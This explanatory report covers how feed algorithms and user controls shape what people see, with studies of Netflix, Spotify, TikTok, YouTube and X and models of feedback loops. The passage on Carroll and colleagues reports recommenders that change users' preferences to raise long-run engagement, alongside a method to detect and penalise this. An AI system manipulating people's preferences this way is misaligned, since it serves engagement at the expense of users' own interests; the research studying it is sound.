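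| Bonsai | Sources, content and order | Nothing, unless she edits her instructions |
| MySky | Sources and ranking weights | Predicted engagement and some of the sources |
| Instagram, Threads and TikTok | Topics or requests | Most of the ranking |

Bonsai puts viewers' instructions ahead of their behaviour. Several participants found this a relief, because they could like a friend's post without worrying about getting more like it. One said that on other platforms, even pausing over a post could fill the feed with similar ones. But others missed having a feed that learned from them. The participant who had been happy to escape politics also wanted "to continue to be lazy", and suggested combining instructions with behaviour.

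MySky adds a post's scores for engagement and for values, and the viewer sets the weight of each. Suppose an angry post scores 0.8 for predicted engagement and 0.2 for being constructive, while a thoughtful one scores 0.4 and 0.7. With equal weights of 0.5, the thoughtful post ranks first, by 0.55 to 0.50. If the viewer raises the weight of engagement to 0.7 and lowers that of constructiveness to 0.3, the angry post ranks first, by 0.62 to 0.49.

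On most platforms the viewer cannot see these proportions. A request that works at first can also stop working. Suppose a platform responds to a request for less politics by taking 0.2 off the score of every political post. A political post with a predicted engagement of 0.50 falls to 0.30, below a gardening post at 0.40. The viewer argues with the few political posts that still get through, so the model raises its prediction for such posts to 0.65. A political post now scores 0.45 and ranks above the gardening post, even though the viewer has not withdrawn her request. The platform could prevent this by removing all political posts from her feed, or by not letting the model learn from her replies to them.

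Users' accounts are consistent with this kind of drift, though they don't prove it. A participant in the Alexandria interviews used "not interested" buttons but would "wind back up in that same topic space". El Malki and colleagues heard similar complaints about X and Bluesky, including from someone who still saw political posts on Bluesky after muting 30 keywords. The same person said "not interested" worked well on X. X weighs predicted "not interested" responses against predicted likes and replies, so the button could work well for a subject a viewer always ignores but badly for one she often argues about.

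It is unclear whether a viewer's earlier request should always override what they watch later. If the man who asked for less poker in January watches a poker video in March, he has probably had a lapse. But a woman who asked for less football in January and watches every match of the World Cup in June has probably changed her mind. Their viewing records might look alike, so a system that always follows the old request would work well for him but not for her. The platform could ask them whether the request still stands. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest a simpler version, in which a viewer can adjust her settings without starting again by marking a post as fitting her values.

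The extensions for X have a further problem when people use them for a long time. A viewer who sees more posts about caring may like more of them, and X will learn from those likes. X might then supply more such posts, so her chosen values would affect which posts she gets as well as their order. Both research teams warn that viewers could end up seeing little that challenges their values.

### How many people use these controls

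By September 2026, MySky had more than 60,000 daily users, according to DiResta and Kramer. Bluesky had about a million daily users that April, according to Willison (2026), so roughly 6% of them may use MySky. That is a large share for a new tool, but it probably overstates interest in the controls, because it includes people who open the feed and never touch a slider, and because Bluesky attracts people who want to choose their own feeds.

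Willison also describes For You, a feed that a Bluesky user runs from a computer in his living room for around 72,000 people. It recommends posts liked by people who like the same things as the viewer, so one of the popular alternatives ranks posts by engagement even on a network designed to let users choose their feeds. Some people who leave a platform's default feed may just want better recommendations, rather than to set values.

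Effort is a likely reason. Of the 15 people who used Bonsai, four worked hard on their feeds and thought it was worth it. Five made few changes and were content. The other six were disappointed with their first feed and either gave up on it or built a different one. People who had used older feed-building tools, which require users to write rules, found Bonsai easy, but people used to feeds that need no work found it demanding.

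Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Designing Usable Controls for Customizable Social Media Feeds*, also see usability as a major barrier. They put the controls inside the Bluesky feed, so people can adjust it as they read instead of opening a separate page. Their user study suggests this increases people's sense of control.

El Malki and colleagues warn of "user agency theatre", in which a company points to rarely used controls to justify keeping its profitable default ranking. A company could answer this criticism by publishing how many people use each control and how much it changes their feeds.

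### What European law requires

Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except those run by small companies, to explain in plain language the main criteria behind their recommendations and any options viewers have for changing those criteria. If a platform offers several options, it must let viewers switch between them at any time, from the part of the screen where the recommendations appear.

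Article 38 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one option for each of their recommendation systems that does not rely on profiling. Profiling means using personal data to assess or predict things such as a person's interests. A chronological feed of followed accounts can meet this requirement.

Neither article gives viewers a right to choose topics or set the weight of a value. A company also has little reason to promote the option the law does require. El Malki and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 in which semi-chronological feeds reduced the time people spent on Facebook by 20% and on Instagram by 10%. Tech and Social Cohesion reports that Meta's recent settlement with most U.S. states includes a chronological option for teenagers, but objects that debates like this one treat chronological order as the only alternative to the company's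 own ranking.

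## How can curation reinforce the preferences a viewer already has?

When a platform learns what a viewer likes and gives her more of it, people call this reinforcement, but they use the word for four different changes, each of which can happen without the others:

- Exposure narrows. A woman opens a video app only for cookery and skips everything else. The app stops offering her anything else, and she goes on watching the same videos.
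- Consumption narrows. A new father has twenty minutes to himself each evening. He picks a comedy from the same varied home screen and skips the long films, though he likes them as much as ever.
- The preference itself changes. A man cooks every night to a feed that is half pop and half jazz. After a year he loves the jazz, though the mix has stayed the same.
- Viewers become more alike. Two sisters enjoy the same ten subjects, but a service shows each of them a different five. It then switches both to the same five, so each still gets as much variety as before.

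The usual labels blur these differences. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) uses "filter bubble" to mean that the system selects a narrow range of content, and "echo chamber" to mean that the viewer's own interest changes. Most other writers use "echo chamber" for a setting where people meet mostly views they already share.

### A loop that works without any change in taste

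Suppose a viewer likes documentaries and comedy in a ratio of 60 to 40, and her viewing so far has matched that ratio. The service shows each genre in proportion to the square of its share of her past viewing. She then watches each genre in proportion to how much of it the service shows her, multiplied by how much she likes it. After one round:

share of documentaries = (0.6² × 0.6) / (0.6² × 0.6 + 0.4² × 0.4) = 0.216 / 0.280 = 77%

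| Round | Documentaries shown | Documentaries watched | Entropy of her viewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 60% | 0.97 bits |
| 1 | 69% | 77% | 0.78 bits |
| 2 | 92% | 94% | 0.31 bits |

Entropy, a measure of variety shown in the last column, falls by about two-thirds, although she likes comedy as much as before. Her taste counts twice because it affects both what the service shows her and what she picks from it. Squaring speeds up the narrowing but doesn't cause it. If the service showed genres in proportion to their past share, documentaries would still rise to 69% and then 77%. If it ignored her history and showed both genres equally, documentaries would stay at 60%.

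The same loop can also strengthen a preference she doesn't have. Suppose she prefers documentaries, but a houseguest uses her account for the first week, so they make up only 30% of the recorded viewing. Once she has the account to herself, their share falls to 22% and then 10%, and her record looks like a comedy fan's.

This kind of loop amplifies whatever behaviour the system counts. If the system counts angry replies, as Epstein and colleagues suspect X does, it can reinforce a viewer's habit of arguing while filling her feed with posts that express values she opposes.

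### How researchers measure variety

To calculate entropy, researchers multiply each genre's share of viewing by the logarithm of that share, add up the results and reverse the sign:

entropy = −Σ (share × log₂ share)

The Shannon entropy of a person's viewing across genres is 0 if she watches a single genre, 1 bit if she divides her time equally between two, and 2 bits if she divides it equally among four. The result depends on how finely researchers divide the genres. Someone who watches only documentaries scores 0 if "documentary" is one category, even if the films cover twenty countries.

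Concentration indices, by contrast, rise as viewing becomes less varied. One is the sum of the squared shares, which rises from 0.52 to 0.65 to 0.90 in the example. Another, the Gini coefficient, is 0 when every item gets equal attention and approaches 1 when a single item out of many gets nearly all of it.

Any of these measures can describe one person's viewing (individual diversity) or everyone's viewing combined (aggregate diversity). To compare two people, researchers often use the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items both have watched by the number at least one of them has watched.

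| Two viewers | Entropy for each | Entropy for both together | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| One watches only documentaries, the other only comedy | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 |
| Both divide their time equally between the two | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 |
| Both watch only comedy | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 |

Each viewer in the top row has a narrow feed, but the feeds are varied when combined. A company that measured only aggregate diversity couldn't distinguish these viewers from the pair in the middle row. Measuring only individual diversity can also mislead, because a system can show everyone the same varied list. *Understanding Diversity in Session-Based Recommendation* (2022) points out that this gives high individual diversity without high aggregate diversity.

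Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, place genres along a scale and define the filter bubble effect as the variance between viewers' average positions divided by the average variance within each viewer's own consumption. If two viewers have averages of 2 and 8, and each has a variance of 1 around their own average, the filter bubble effect is 9. If recommendations of popular hits then move their averages to 4 and 6, the effect drops to 1, though neither viewer watches a wider range than before.

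In simulations by Anwar and colleagues, recommendations based on past behaviour weakened the filter bubble mainly by drawing people towards the same blockbusters. The recommendations had little effect on how varied each person's consumption was. A platform could therefore report a weaker filter bubble when its viewers had only become more alike in what they watched.

### Models in which tastes stay fixed

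Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated what happens when a system trains on choices that its own recommendations influenced. Each of 100 artificial users chose one item per round, based on its place in the list and what they knew of its value to them. Users would choose an item in tenth place only if it seemed about 6.3 times as valuable as the top item.

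When the researchers trained the systems only once, users became slightly more alike and then returned to the level that perfect recommendations would produce. Retraining the systems every round pushed similarity above that level without a matching gain in value. This happened with every method except random recommendations. People who got less value from the service generally had more in common with their nearest neighbour, which suggests that the system was steering people with unusual tastes towards other people's choices.

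These results depend on users giving rank a lot of weight and on the system treating every choice as evidence of taste. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues adjusted the training data to account for what the system had shown users, which made users less alike and gave them more value.

Viewers benefit from some overlap in what they choose. In the model in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (2019), part of an item's value is the same for everyone, but people don't know it in advance. Without recommendations, they each stay within their own part of the catalogue and miss items that nearly everyone would enjoy, so their choices overlap less than would be best for them.

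Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, used records of 1,021 Amazon shoppers and 366 listeners on the music site Last.fm to simulate two years of choices. They retrained the recommender monthly and varied how often people followed its recommendations, from never to always. At the end, people who followed more recommendations generally spread their consumption more evenly, especially on Last.fm. But consumption became less even over the two years at every rate of following, which a comparison only at the end would have missed.

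The researchers blame the feedback loop for this decline. But the rates they tested included zero, so the recommendations cannot be the whole cause. Simulated people who chose for themselves drew 40% of their options from items they had often consumed before and another 40% from popular items, and this mix may be enough to narrow their consumption.

The measure can also be misleading, because it compares only the items a person has consumed at least once. In the earlier example, the viewer's Gini coefficient reaches 0.44 when documentaries make up 94% of her viewing. If she gave up comedy altogether, the coefficient would fall to 0, the same as for someone with perfectly balanced tastes.

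How much people came to resemble one another depended on the service. On Amazon, three of the eight systems more than doubled the average overlap between shoppers when everyone always followed recommendations. On Last.fm, which had more artists and fewer people, the largest increase was about 15%.

### Models in which tastes change

In the simulation by Jiang and colleagues, a person's interest in an item can rise when she clicks on it and fall when she sees it and doesn't click. An interest of 0 gives a 50% chance of a click, and an interest of 1 gives 73%. A small initial interest therefore tends to grow, and a mild dislike tends to deepen. In this model, even a random feed eventually pushes interests to extremes, and the recommender affects only how fast this happens.

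A more accurate recommender generally speeds up this reinforcement, because it shows people the items they are most likely to click. Adding some randomness usually slows it down, but can also help the system find the items whose appeal grows fastest. In the model, the only lasting protection is a steady supply of new items, so that the system never has to show the same one indefinitely.

All this follows from the assumption that interest reinforces itself without limit. Someone who hears a favourite song forty times in a week may tire of it, and a model that gave boredom enough weight would predict that interests level off.

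*Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics* (Davidson and Ye, 2025) applies a similar idea to opinions, measured on a scale from −1 to 1. Viewers watch content for longer when it is on their side of the scale, and the longer they watch, the closer they move to its position. With the researchers' settings, a viewer at 0.2 who sees a video at 1 watches 73% of it and moves to 0.73. If she instead sees a video at −1, she watches 27% of it and moves to −0.09.

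In simulations with 500 viewers, populations that started mostly neutral became more polarised. When the recommender kept closely to what had worked before, the spread of opinions grew by about 34%. Populations that were already polarised became less so. In one run, a nearly neutral video went viral and opinions moved towards it, so viewers became both more alike and less extreme.

A single real video is unlikely to move anyone that far. The researchers found similar patterns with viewers who were much harder to influence, but they still assumed that people spend longest on what they agree with. That assumption is doubtful for a network like X, where people also stop to argue.

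Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, ask how a company could detect changes in preference before releasing a new system. They train a model on records of what a service offered people and what they chose. The model estimates each person's preferences and predicts how those preferences would change under a different recommender.

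The researchers then judge the recommender's output by three sets of preferences: those the viewer has by that point, those she started with, and those she would have developed with a random feed. They call preference changes under a random feed "natural". The table gives average scores for their simulated viewers.

| What the recommender aims for | Value by current preferences | By starting preferences | By "natural" preferences |
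|---|---|---|---|
| The viewer's next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| All three kinds of value, over the long run | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that aimed for long-run engagement produced 31% more of it than the one that aimed for the next choice. But it did so by changing what people wanted, and its recommendations had no value when judged by their starting preferences. A recommender that took all three kinds of value into account avoided most of this change. Its engagement was about 30% lower than the long-run recommender's, which the researchers describe as a slight loss, though a company might disagree.

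The simulated viewers tended to adopt preferences that were easier to satisfy, and the researchers deliberately made the system benefit more from some preferences than others. The results show that the method can detect manipulation in a simulation where the system benefits from it. Carroll and colleagues note that no one has measured how much manipulation happens on real services. A random feed is also a questionable standard for what is natural, since it reflects whatever people happen to upload.

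### A week-long campaign that changed later feeds

Some field evidence suggests that platforms learn from behaviour they caused. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign that one of China's largest short-video platforms ran in spring 2022. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips of under 30 seconds telling viewers to go to sleep. For about a week, the platform ranked these clips higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users. It stopped boosting the clips for each user once one had appeared in their feed, so the campaign directly changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos in that user's daily feed.

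The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. Late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign and total use by 2.18%. Eight weeks later, late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

The mix of videos changed too. Games made up 3.92% of the comparison group's recommendations and about 4.07% of the campaign group's, both during the campaign and over the next eight weeks. Videos about books fell from 1.26% to about 1.23%. The shifts were small, but they outlasted the boost, and the categories that gained most tended to be popular with people who liked celebrity videos.

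Luo and colleagues think the platform had shown some people too few celebrity videos to detect that they would enjoy them. Those viewers' reactions to the clips provided the missing data, and the system then adjusted the rest of their feeds. On this account, the platform had better data about viewers' tastes, which had not changed. The researchers did not report how varied each person's feed was, so the experiment does not show that feeds became narrower.

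Because the platform assigned people at random, the experiment gives good evidence that the campaign had lasting effects, but the reason for them is less clear. The researchers estimate that seeing a clip raised late-night use by 93% among the people the boost reached, which is hard to believe of one short video. They also point to larger changes among people who had previously seen a moderate number of celebrity videos, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

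The clips could have acted as advertising for celebrities or for the platform. Use of live streams did not change, which is evidence against a general increase in attachment to the platform. Alternatively, people who stay up later may see a different mix of videos, because the ranking takes the time of day into account.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

A platform can also influence what people see later by changing whom they follow. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users of X to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed in the summer of 2023 and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. About three-quarters of the 4,965 people who finished had been using the algorithmic feed before the study.

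| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 SD | −0.06 SD (not significant) |
| Conservative attitudes to policy and current events | +0.12 SD | +0.02 SD (not significant) |
| Conservative activists among followed accounts | +0.18 SD | −0.01 SD (not significant) |

Switching the algorithm on made people's views on policy and current events more conservative, for example on the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. Switching it off had no comparable effect. Neither change significantly affected which party people supported or how much they disliked the other side.

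Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people followed. The algorithm introduced people to conservative activists, and some followed them. To isolate the effect of these choices, the researchers looked at what people's chronological feeds would contain after the study. These feeds had 60% more posts from conservative accounts for people who had switched to the algorithm than for people who had stayed on the chronological setting.

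A chronological feed can therefore carry the effects of an earlier algorithm, which makes it a less neutral baseline than it appears. These effects may help explain why chronological feeds had no effect on polarization in the experiments run with Meta.

No one in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the study did not directly observe views persisting without it. Instead, it compared people who had previously used different feeds. About 1,200 had used the chronological one, often by choice, and they may respond differently to new content. The researchers adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but acknowledge they could not rule out differences in personality.

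The results also only partly fit reinforcement. The effect seemed to come from Republicans and independents, which would fit a feed that strengthens existing leanings, but the sample was too small to establish that. X's algorithm also gave Democrats a larger share of conservative posts than their chronological feeds did, so some of the change in attitudes may reflect what X promoted more than what viewers already preferred.

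### When is reinforcement harmful?

A woman takes up the cello at fifty. Within months her feed is nearly all cello, she watches little else, and she loves the instrument more than when she started. It would be strange to call this reinforcement a harm, because she chose the interest, knows what else is available, and could search for something different at any time.

Suppose a man watches crime documentaries while he is ill over the winter, and by spring the service has stopped showing him comedies. He would enjoy them as much as before, but he assumes he has outgrown them. His viewing record looks much like the cellist's, but with a different subject. Because he can't click on comedies he never sees, his behaviour shows no sign that he has lost anything.

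*How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) suggests why such a loss could last. In its model, a consumer is unsure of her own preferences and learns them by trying things, while a provider chooses what she tries. She learns most when she tries one thing at a time, and little when the things she tries always come together. A listener whose feed contains only slow jazz cannot tell whether she likes jazz or slow music. If she decides she likes slow music, she may turn down fast jazz she would have loved.

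The service could check whether the man still likes comedies by offering him a few good ones or asking if he misses them. These checks would help less if his preference had really changed. Someone whom a feed has drawn into gambling may say he enjoys it, just as the cellist says she enjoys the cello. The method Carroll and colleagues propose could flag both people, because both now want things they did not want at the start. The researchers intend a flag to prompt a closer look, since they do not want a system that keeps people's tastes fixed.

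One test is whether the person would have welcomed the change beforehand. The cellist would probably have been delighted to hear how her year would go, but the gambler would probably have closed the app if told what was ahead.

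## Do engagement-driven recommendations narrow what people watch?

Experiments on real services suggest that personal recommendations can narrow what each person watches or hears while spreading the whole audience across more of the catalogue. The evidence for the wider spread is stronger, because few experiments have measured how varied each person's viewing is.

### What happened when Netflix improved its recommender

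*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) describes a 60-day experiment on more than 8.5 million Netflix subscribers, from February to April 2025. Netflix froze its recommender for one group at the start. The other group, like most subscribers, received every update released during the experiment. The updates were routine technical changes, such as new model designs and different weights for plays and thumbs-up ratings, and none was designed to promote less popular titles. The experiment therefore compares a mature recommender with a slightly better one, and cannot show what people would watch without recommendations.

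| Measure | Change with the updated recommender |
|---|---|
| Hours watched | +0.37% |
| Plays | +0.62% |
| Different titles each subscriber played | +1.2% |
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |
| Concentration of recommendations | −5.7% |
| Concentration of plays | −1.2% |

Concentration here is the sum of the titles' squared shares, which is high when a few titles dominate. It fell much more for recommendations than for plays, perhaps because people could still search for a hit or continue a series they had started.

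The researchers also sorted titles by how often people played them into "superstars" (the top 5%), the "middle-tail" (the next 45%) and the "long-tail" (the bottom half). The updated recommender showed superstars less often and middle-tail titles more often, and plays shifted in the same direction, but the long tail hardly changed.

The number of titles that subscribers watched for at least 45 minutes, or to the end if shorter, rose by 1.3%, so they were not simply sampling more titles and giving up on them. But the average title they started suited them no better than before, and slightly worse on two of the measures. The researchers suggest that people were trying titles they would otherwise have skipped.

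### Why better predictions help moderately popular titles

In the researchers' model, a viewer's enjoyment of a title is the sum of two parts:

enjoyment = general popularity + personal fit

The recommender is designed to pick the title each viewer would enjoy most. It has plenty of data about hits but little about titles few people have watched, so when its predictions are uncertain, it recommends a hit.

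Suppose a service has 100 viewers and three titles. A hit comedy is the best choice for 60 viewers, a Korean drama for 30 and an obscure documentary for 10. The old recommender identifies 50% of the drama's potential fans and 10% of the documentary's, and recommends the comedy to everyone else. An improved recommender identifies 70% and 20%.

| Title | Viewers who get it from the old recommender | From the improved one |
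|---|---|---|
| Hit comedy | 84 | 77 |
| Korean drama | 15 | 21 |
| Obscure documentary | 1 | 2 |

The recommender's accuracy doubles for the documentary, but so few people would like it best that only one more viewer gets it, compared with six more for the drama. The comedy's fans were already getting it. Total viewing can also rise, because some drama fans would have watched nothing if offered only the comedy. Aridor and colleagues expect this pattern in fairly mature systems, where hits already reach their fans but obscure titles still produce too little data.

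The recommendations in this example are less concentrated, but each viewer still gets only one, so nobody's range has widened. Some viewers' ranges may have shrunk. If the six newly identified drama fans already watch mostly Korean dramas, they have lost the comedy, which was the only unfamiliar thing they were being shown.

The same could be true of Netflix. Subscribers played 1.2% more titles, but people who already watched crime series could have just played more crime series. The researchers classified titles by popularity, which doesn't measure how many genres each person watched. All six researchers worked for Netflix during the project, so it would be useful for outsiders to check this with the company's data.

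### How Netflix compares with simpler recommenders

Two months of updates can change a recommender only slightly. To compare larger changes, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues simulated replacing Netflix's system altogether in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2026, first released in 2025).

The researchers used 35 days of viewing by about two million American Netflix subscribers to model how people choose among roughly 7,000 titles. In the model, a title becomes more attractive when it appears on the home page. They estimated what people would watch if Netflix chose recommendations at random, showed everyone the most popular titles, or used matrix factorization. Matrix factorization finds patterns in who watched what, and Netflix relied on it about ten years earlier.

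| Replacement for the current system | Chance of watching anything on a given day | Concentration (sum of squared shares) | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% | −0.7% |
| Most popular titles | −12% | +42.5% | −0.1% |
| Matrix factorization | −4% | +37.5% | +1.1% |

By the first measure of concentration, Netflix's current system spreads viewing almost as widely as random recommendations do, and much more widely than the older method. But the Gini coefficient hardly changes in any of the comparisons. The first measure squares each title's share, which gives most of the weight to the biggest titles, while the Gini coefficient compares every title with every other. The current system seems to have made the biggest hits less dominant without making viewing much more equal across the rest of the catalogue.

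The researchers also estimated why people are more likely to watch a title when Netflix recommends it to them. About 51% of the difference was because Netflix picked people who were already more likely to watch the title. Another 42% was because those people responded more strongly to the recommendation than an average subscriber would, and only 7% came from the general effect of showing a title. Much of the system's success therefore depends on following viewers' existing tastes, so viewing could be spread widely across the catalogue even if each person watches a narrow range.

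These estimates come from a model, which the researchers checked with an experiment that showed people more titles from some categories and fewer from others. The model's predictions of how viewers would switch between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with the switching that occurred. But replacing the whole recommender would be a much bigger change than any in the experiment. The researchers also used a basic, untuned version of matrix factorization, which may make the current system look better. Five of the six researchers were Netflix employees with a financial stake in the company, and the other had been a paid contractor.

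### Narrower listening on Spotify

In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020), Holtz, Carterette and colleagues measured variety both for each person and across the catalogue. For two weeks in spring 2019, Spotify added a row called "Podcasts to Try" to the home screens of 852,937 subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. Some saw ten podcasts that a model had chosen based largely on their music listening. The others saw the ten podcasts most popular among people of their gender, age group and country.

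| Measure | Change with personal recommendations |
|---|---|
| Podcast plays per person | +28.9% |
| Variety of categories for each listener (entropy) | −11.5% |
| Differences between listeners | +6.0% |
| Concentration across the top 1,000 podcasts (Gini) | 0.692 to 0.642 |

Listening on Spotify became less concentrated across the catalogue, as viewing did on Netflix, but individual listeners' ranges narrowed. The two experiments do not conflict. Judged only by the last row of the table, Spotify's recommendations would appear to increase variety.

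The drop in individual variety was measured only among people who played a podcast, and personal recommendations led 36% more people to play one. The two groups of listeners may therefore have differed in other ways. To account for this, Holtz and colleagues estimated the effect on people who would have listened with either set of recommendations, and found a drop of about the same size. When they included people who played nothing, whose entropy is zero, average variety rose by 21%. This increase reflects the number of people who started listening and does not show that anyone's tastes broadened.

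The way Spotify counts categories is a bigger problem. Podcasters choose their own category labels, and the researchers divided each play equally among the podcast's labels. Someone who played only *World's Best Parents*, which has four labels, would score as if they had divided their time equally among four genres, while someone who played only *Trial By Stone*, which has one, would score 0. People who played podcasts only because of the personal recommendations averaged about 1.5 plays each, so the labels could have affected the result considerably. The researchers acknowledge that they could not tell how much of the drop came from the personalised group playing podcasts with fewer labels.

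The effects shrank quickly after the two weeks, and some disappeared. This is weak evidence that personalisation has no lasting effect, because Spotify removed the row from a person's screen as soon as they played or followed one podcast. Spotify also gave everyone the personalised version in late May, which would have hidden later differences between the groups.

Earlier studies that Holtz and colleagues cite had mixed results. Claussen and colleagues found that personalised news reduced the variety of what each reader chose, including in parts of the site without personalisation. Lee and Hosanagar found that recommendations left individual variety unchanged or slightly higher but concentrated sales on fewer products. In an observational study of Spotify, Anderson and colleagues found that people's listening was more varied when they chose for themselves than when they followed recommendations.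 People with varied tastes were also less likely to leave the service, so a company that narrows what people hear may lose listeners.

### Narrow days and varied months on TikTok

A short-video app can learn an interest within minutes. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) tested TikTok with accounts that searched for a topic and watched 25 videos about it. The accounts then watched every video on that topic in their feeds and skipped everything else. Of the next 200 videos, 89 were about cooking on the cooking accounts, and 89 were about sports betting on the sports betting accounts. Few real viewers are this selective, and more than half of the videos were still about other things.

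*Counting How the Seconds Count* (Masood, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) analysed TikTok histories donated by 100 people. A program used pictures and sound to sort 2.65 million videos into 100 groups, such as pet videos or people talking to the camera while cooking. On a typical day, TikTok showed a person videos from about 52 groups, but the person spent about half of their viewing time on five of them. About four of those five groups changed from one day to the next. Over six months, people spent only about 22% of their viewing time on their top five groups.

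Someone can therefore watch a narrow range of videos each evening and a wide range over several months. Some of the daily change is probably due to chance, since one or two long videos can make a group one of the day's favourites. Over time, the videos people saw also had fewer likes, which suggests that TikTok was moving people away from general hits, as Netflix did.

Masood and colleagues also asked 68 people to browse their own TikTok feeds for ten minutes and rate the quality of the videos from 1 to 7. Ratings were slightly higher when the mix of videos differed more from the person's history. The researchers conclude that people like novelty, but they did not assign people to more or less novel sessions, so the link may have another cause.

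The number of videos people saw could explain why they gave more novel sessions higher ratings. They saw an average of 20 to 30 videos in a session, too few to represent 100 groups, and a session with fewer videos will usually resemble a person's history even less. Someone who enjoys the videos will watch each one for longer and see fewer of them in ten minutes. Her session would then seem more novel and she would rate it higher, even if she had no interest in novelty.

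*WatchLens* (2026) describes a small experiment in which a site recommended either more videos from the same category as the short video people were watching or an even mix from five categories. People who got the mix returned to the main feed more often, but were about as likely as the others to leave the site. If this holds on larger services, a company that wants people to keep playing recommended videos has some reason to recommend similar videos, but little reason to fear that variety will drive viewers away.

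### How much do people narrow their own choices?

A varied list of recommendations can still lead to narrow reading if people keep choosing the same kind of article. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) compared the stated preferences, recommendations and clicks of people who used a mobile news app between January and June 2026. The most common category made up 37% of recommendations but 69% of clicks.

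Readers' stated interests predicted their main interest better than they predicted the full range of what they opened. For 77% of readers, the category they clicked on most was among the interests they had listed, compared with 62% when Park randomly swapped the lists between readers. But the average overlap between a reader's listed interests and their top three categories was only 0.23 on the Jaccard index, where 1 is a perfect match.

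Only 11.3% of clicks were on articles in the reader's recommendation list for that day, slightly above the 9.1% that Park would expect by chance. About 65% of clicks came from headline sections. Narrow reading could therefore be due as much to which stories the app put in the headlines as to readers' tastes or the recommendation list, and doesn't necessarily mean that the app offered variety and readers rejected it.

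Part of the gap also arises because some readers open few articles. A reader who opens two articles cannot cover more than two categories, even if the recommendations cover ten. To correct for this, Park randomly sampled each reader's recommendations, matching the sample size to the number of articles the reader had opened. The average difference in entropy was 0.29 before this correction. Afterward, it was 0.03 for readers with at least five clicks and 0.01 for those with at least ten. Clicks were still somewhat more concentrated than recommendations on another measure, the sum of squared shares, so readers seem to narrow the range a little themselves.

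The app recorded which articles people opened but not how long they read them. Someone might open five articles about football, close four immediately and spend twenty minutes on one report about a war. The records also don't show whether people saw the recommendations.

### Separating YouTube's recommendations from viewers' choices

Researchers have disagreed about whether YouTube leads people to partisan videos. Some sent bots (programs that watch videos automatically) to follow its recommendations and found a political bias. Others tracked real viewers for months and found that, on average, the viewers did not watch more radical videos over time. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) argue in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* that neither approach can separate the recommender's effect from the viewer's own choices.

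The researchers combined the two approaches. Four bots first watched the same 60 videos as a real person, so that YouTube would treat them alike. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the person had chosen. The other three followed recommendations. One always took the top video in the sidebar, another picked at random from the sidebar, and the third picked at random from the home page. They repeated this with the viewing histories of 125 people, 93 of whom had watched a lot of far-right news.

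On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those watched by the bot that copied the person's viewing. The difference was small for people who watched mainstream news and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. A separate test of heavy viewers of far-left videos gave similar results.

In another experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. After 30 to 40 of these, far-right videos nearly disappeared from the sidebar. The home page adjusted more slowly and still offered a few after 90, and a longer far-right history delayed the change further. A viewer can thus change her recommendations fairly quickly by changing what she watches, but she has to keep choosing different videos while YouTube still offers some of the old kind.

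The experiment is good evidence that, by early 2023, YouTube was not steering most of these viewers towards more extreme videos than they chose themselves. It does not show what they would have watched without a recommender, because they had probably found some of their videos through YouTube's suggestions. It only compares choosing videos with following recommendations blindly. If earlier recommendations had helped create a taste for far-right videos, the researchers would count that taste as the viewer's own.

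A less partisan feed is also not necessarily more varied, since a feed of only football videos could score as moderate. Hosseinmardi and colleagues add that the histories they used came from desktop computers. They also note that YouTube had changed its algorithm in 2019 to reduce harmful recommendations, so earlier claims about the site may have been right at the time.

### Why the findings differ

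These studies compare recommendations with different things and measure different kinds of variety.

| Study | Comparison | Variety for each person | Spread across the catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aridor and colleagues | The same recommender without recent updates | More titles; genres not measured | Wider |
| Zielnicki and colleagues | Simulated alternatives | Not measured | Wider than with popular titles or the older method |
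| Holtz and colleagues | Podcasts popular with similar people | Narrower | Wider |
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues | The viewer's own next choices | Less partisan; variety not measured | Not measured |

Whether personalised recommendations narrow what people see can depend on what they replace. A list of the ten most popular podcasts may cover comedy, crime, politics and sport, because it combines the tastes of many people. If a service replaces it with ten podcasts for a football fan, that person's list becomes narrower, while less popular podcasts gain listeners. On a news site whose usual front page concentrates on a few sections, personalisation could instead broaden what readers see. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) found that personalisation spread recommendations and clicks slightly more evenly across a news service's sections.

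Almost any personalised feed would look narrow beside a random one. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* describes how an Indian platform similar to TikTok replaced the personalised feeds of about two million people with randomly picked posts. People viewed fewer posts as a result, so offering more variety does not necessarily lead people to view a wider variety of posts.

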